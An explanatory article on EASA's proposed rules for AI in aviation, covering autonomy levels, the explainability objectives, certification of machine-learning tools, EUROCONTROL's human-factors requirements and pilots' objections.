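The November 2025 proposal would turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI into detailed specifications for aviation. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each part of the industry, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). When EASA (2026) described its recent work to a conference of aviation authorities in September, it listed the first proposal but not the second. EASA's plan for the rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, would amend the regulations on air traffic management, controller licensing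 and U-space, among others. The rules could therefore eventually apply to drone traffic services, whose current standards mostly concern messages between machines.

The FAA was in the group that helped develop the European proposal, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that the FAA has also issued its own initial guidance on certifying AI.

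### How much authority does the software have?

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. A Level 0 system only gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision. EASA's concept paper divides the higher levels in two and gives an example of each.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, whose work hardly changes | A conflict probe that uses AI to predict climbs | Nothing beyond existing practice |
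| 1B | The person, with advice from AI | Choosing the best route | Enough to decide whether to use the advice |
| 2A | AI can carry out assigned tasks under full oversight | Detecting and resolving conflicts | Enough to cooperate with the AI |
| 2B | Both, adjusting the plan together | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate |
| 3A | AI, unless the person overrides it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override it when necessary |
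| 3B | AI alone | A fully autonomous sector | Nothing, because there is no user |

The same conflict-resolution software could fall into two of these levels. It is Level 1B if it suggests a turn and the controller decides whether to tell the pilot to make it. It is Level 2A if it sends the turn to the aircraft unless the controller stops it. The FAA's SMART would probably count as Level 1, because managers decide whether to use its recommendations.

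The UTM supervisor is closest to Level 3A, which Issue 02 does not cover. Proposed Issue 03 covers Level 3A and adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic (EASA, 2026). In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A system to receive approval before 2035, and expects Level 3B approval only in 2050.

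Drone traffic software may arrive sooner, because much of it does not learn from data. Issue 02 applies only to machine learning, so it would not cover the Delft route planner or Agent Mallard, which both use fixed rules to search for solutions. Yet a controller could find their choices just as puzzling as a neural network's. It would make more sense for regulators to base explanation requirements on what the person has to decide than on the type of algorithm.

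Level 3B has a similar gap. A fully autonomous sector has no user, but the controller of an adjacent sector still needs to know, before handing over an aircraft, what the system will do with it.

### What an explanation has to achieve

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. It distinguishes developers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need to know how the model works internally, from controllers and pilots, who need an explanation that suits their current task.

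Ten numbered objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, cover the second group. For each output, the developer must first determine whether the user needs an explanation. If so, the explanation must be clear and let the user judge whether the decision is appropriate. EASA suggests that the explanation might include the software's goal, the factors it took into account, any trade-off it made (between safety margin and fuel, for instance) and its data sources. It might also describe the conditions under which the developer trained the software.

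This is a better test than acceptance, which most of the experiments with controllers measured. EASA also accepts that an explanation can lower trust, for example by warning of a malfunction.

The objectives on detail and timing fit what controllers told researchers. Explanations should be short when time is critical and fuller otherwise, with more detail available on request. If there is no time, the explanation can come afterwards. EASA counts what people learn about the system in training as "latent explainability", since they can use it later to work out for themselves why the software did something.

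Under the guidance on detail, developers should consider how much users trust the system, because people who trust it may accept a shorter explanation. This seems risky. People who trust a system too much are the most likely to miss a bad recommendation, and giving them less information could make this more likely.

### One advisory, objective by objective

In the earlier example of the forbidden cone, two aircraft on crossing paths will pass 2.8 nautical miles apart in a little over two minutes. A machine-learning tool proposes turning the northbound aircraft 15° to the left, which would increase the distance to 6.1 nautical miles. EASA has not published a worked example for this kind of tool, but its objectives suggest what the developer would have to show.

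| Objective | What the controller might see | What the developer might have to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance (EXP-12) | "Pass ahead, 6.1 miles, least delay" | Controllers can use this to tell suitable turns from unsuitable ones |
| Detail (EXP-13 and 14) | A few words, with the other aircraft highlighted | Both new and experienced controllers understand it in busy traffic |
| Timing (EXP-15 and 16) | The reason appears with the advice; a button gives more | Controllers can read it and still act in time |
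| Validity (EXP-17) | The same few words | "Least delay" is really why the tool chose this turn |
| Limits (EXP-18 and 19) | A warning that the tool was not trained for traffic avoiding storms | The tool detects such traffic, and controllers know what to do |

The timing can be calculated. If the controller waits t minutes before the aircraft turns, a 15° turn will produce a miss distance of about

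6.1 − 1.5t

nautical miles. This falls below the 5-mile minimum after about 45 seconds. In that time the controller has to read the advice, judge it and speak to the pilot, who has to read the instruction back and start the turn. Studying the advice for as long as participants did in the ARTIMATION study would use up most or all of the time. For this advisory, a few words are therefore about the limit, and the tool should withdraw or update the advice before it becomes unsafe.

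Validity is probably the hardest objective to meet, and EASA suggests no method for doing so. The TAPAS project explained one model's decisions with a second model that imitated them. Such an explanation is true only where the imitation is accurate, and a controller cannot tell where that is. A developer could test an explanation by changing the factor it names. If the tool still proposed the same left turn when delay no longer counted in its choice, "least delay" might not have been the real reason.

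### Why certifying a learned model is difficult

To get the tool approved, the developer would have to provide more than a good explanation. EASA also requires what it calls learning assurance, which is evidence that the training data represent the traffic the tool will handle and that the model performs well on cases outside its training data.

Conventional certification traces each requirement through the design to the lines of code that fulfil it, so an engineer can point to the code that enforces a 5-mile separation minimum. In a neural network, that behaviour comes from training and is spread over many numerical weights. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier study on certifying neural networks, which found the link between requirements and implementation to be "statistical rather than deterministic". A network that has stopped learning may still give the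 same answer every time it receives the same input, but it is hard to know what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried.

Testing cannot cover every possible combination of positions, speeds and winds. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes one alternative, a program called Reluplex that proves mathematically whether a neural network has a given property. Researchers used it to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Such a proof covers only the properties that people have specified.

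EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, and its American counterpart SAE International have been working on a joint standard for machine learning since 2019. The first ballot on it drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). At the time, they hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives the end of December.

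The 2025 draft of the first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and does not allow the model to keep learning while in use. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes a tool for en-route traffic with built-in explanations, but tools of that kind use reinforcement learning and so could not be covered before the second edition.

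EASA and the industry committee also set different risk limits. European air traffic software has assurance levels from 1, the most demanding, to 4. Under Issue 02, EASA would initially accept supervised learning only at levels 3 and 4, while the committee's draft standard also allows it at level 2. If a conflict-resolution tool needed level 2, its developer could follow the draft standard in full and still not meet the limits EASA set in 2024.

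The draft standard leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE is covering in a separate report. This division worries researchers on HUCAN, a European project on certifying advanced automation. *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, argues that an AI system's safety depends on the people, procedures and other systems around it. The usual assessment methods look for components that fail, and account poorly for feedback and human performance. At Überlingen, TCAS issued correct instructions to both crews, so an analysis of component failures alone would have found no fault in TCAS. The paper adds that moving decisions from people to software changes who is legally responsible for them. HUCAN aims to produce a certification method that covers all of this, along with guidelines for developers.

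### EUROCONTROL's 165 requirements

EUROCONTROL has tried to fill part of this gap with requirements that designers can use from the start. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) lists 165 of them in eight areas, from human-centred design to whether an organisation is ready for the system. They cover more than EASA's objectives do, including staff competence and well-being. The researchers applied them to three prototypes from a European project called HAIKU:

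- FOCUS helps a single pilot who has been startled, for instance by a lightning strike. It tracks where the pilot is looking and highlights the instrument that needs attention.
- COMBI suggests up to three airports when a flight has to divert. It takes less than a minute, compared with 12 to 15 minutes for a crew, and the pilots can question its choices.
- ISA, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, proposes the order in which aircraft should use a single runway.

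The paper reports that the requirements suited prototypes at different stages of design and with different amounts of autonomy, and that the design teams found the requirements acceptable. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the same project produced the requirements and the prototypes, and a design team's approval does not show that the resulting system is safer. In two simulations, the FOCUS prototype helped startled pilots regain control quickly, but the simulations tested the prototype rather than the requirements.

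In one example of ISA's use, a British Airways flight approaches faster than expected, leaving too little room for a KLM flight to take off first. ISA changes the numbers on the controller's electronic flight strips. It can explain the change on request, but the new order takes effect if the controller does nothing for a short time.

A controller busy on the radio may do nothing because they have not noticed the change. An explanation on request does not help someone who does not know there is anything to ask about. EASA's guidance suggests informing people of an action that affects the operation early enough for them to intervene. For ISA, that would mean drawing the controller's attention to the new order and checking in simulations how often it takes effect unseen.

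### Is AI reliable enough for these roles?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks AI is not yet developed enough to have even limited authority in safety-critical work. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, are unsuitable for aircraft or air traffic control. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aviation system. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reports that about two-thirds of respondents to an EASA survey also had reservations.

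EASA replies that it will not lower its safety expectations for AI. It points to its initial limit on how critical an AI system may be, its ban on learning during operation, and its requirement to monitor systems in use. Any model update would have to follow a controlled, documented process.

EASA and the pilots still disagree about black-box models. EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to explain a model fully, and would let them address the remaining risk in other ways. The pilots' position is safer where controllers can work without the software, but it would rule out dense drone traffic as planners now imagine it. Keeping a person nominally in charge offers little protection, and EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

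The pilots also fear that AI will, without warning, produce a made-up answer when it reaches the limits of what it was designed for. EXP-19 addresses this by requiring a warning about unsafe operating conditions. But the software has to detect those conditions first, and Bill Kaliardos of the FAA doubted that automation could reliably warn people before it fails.
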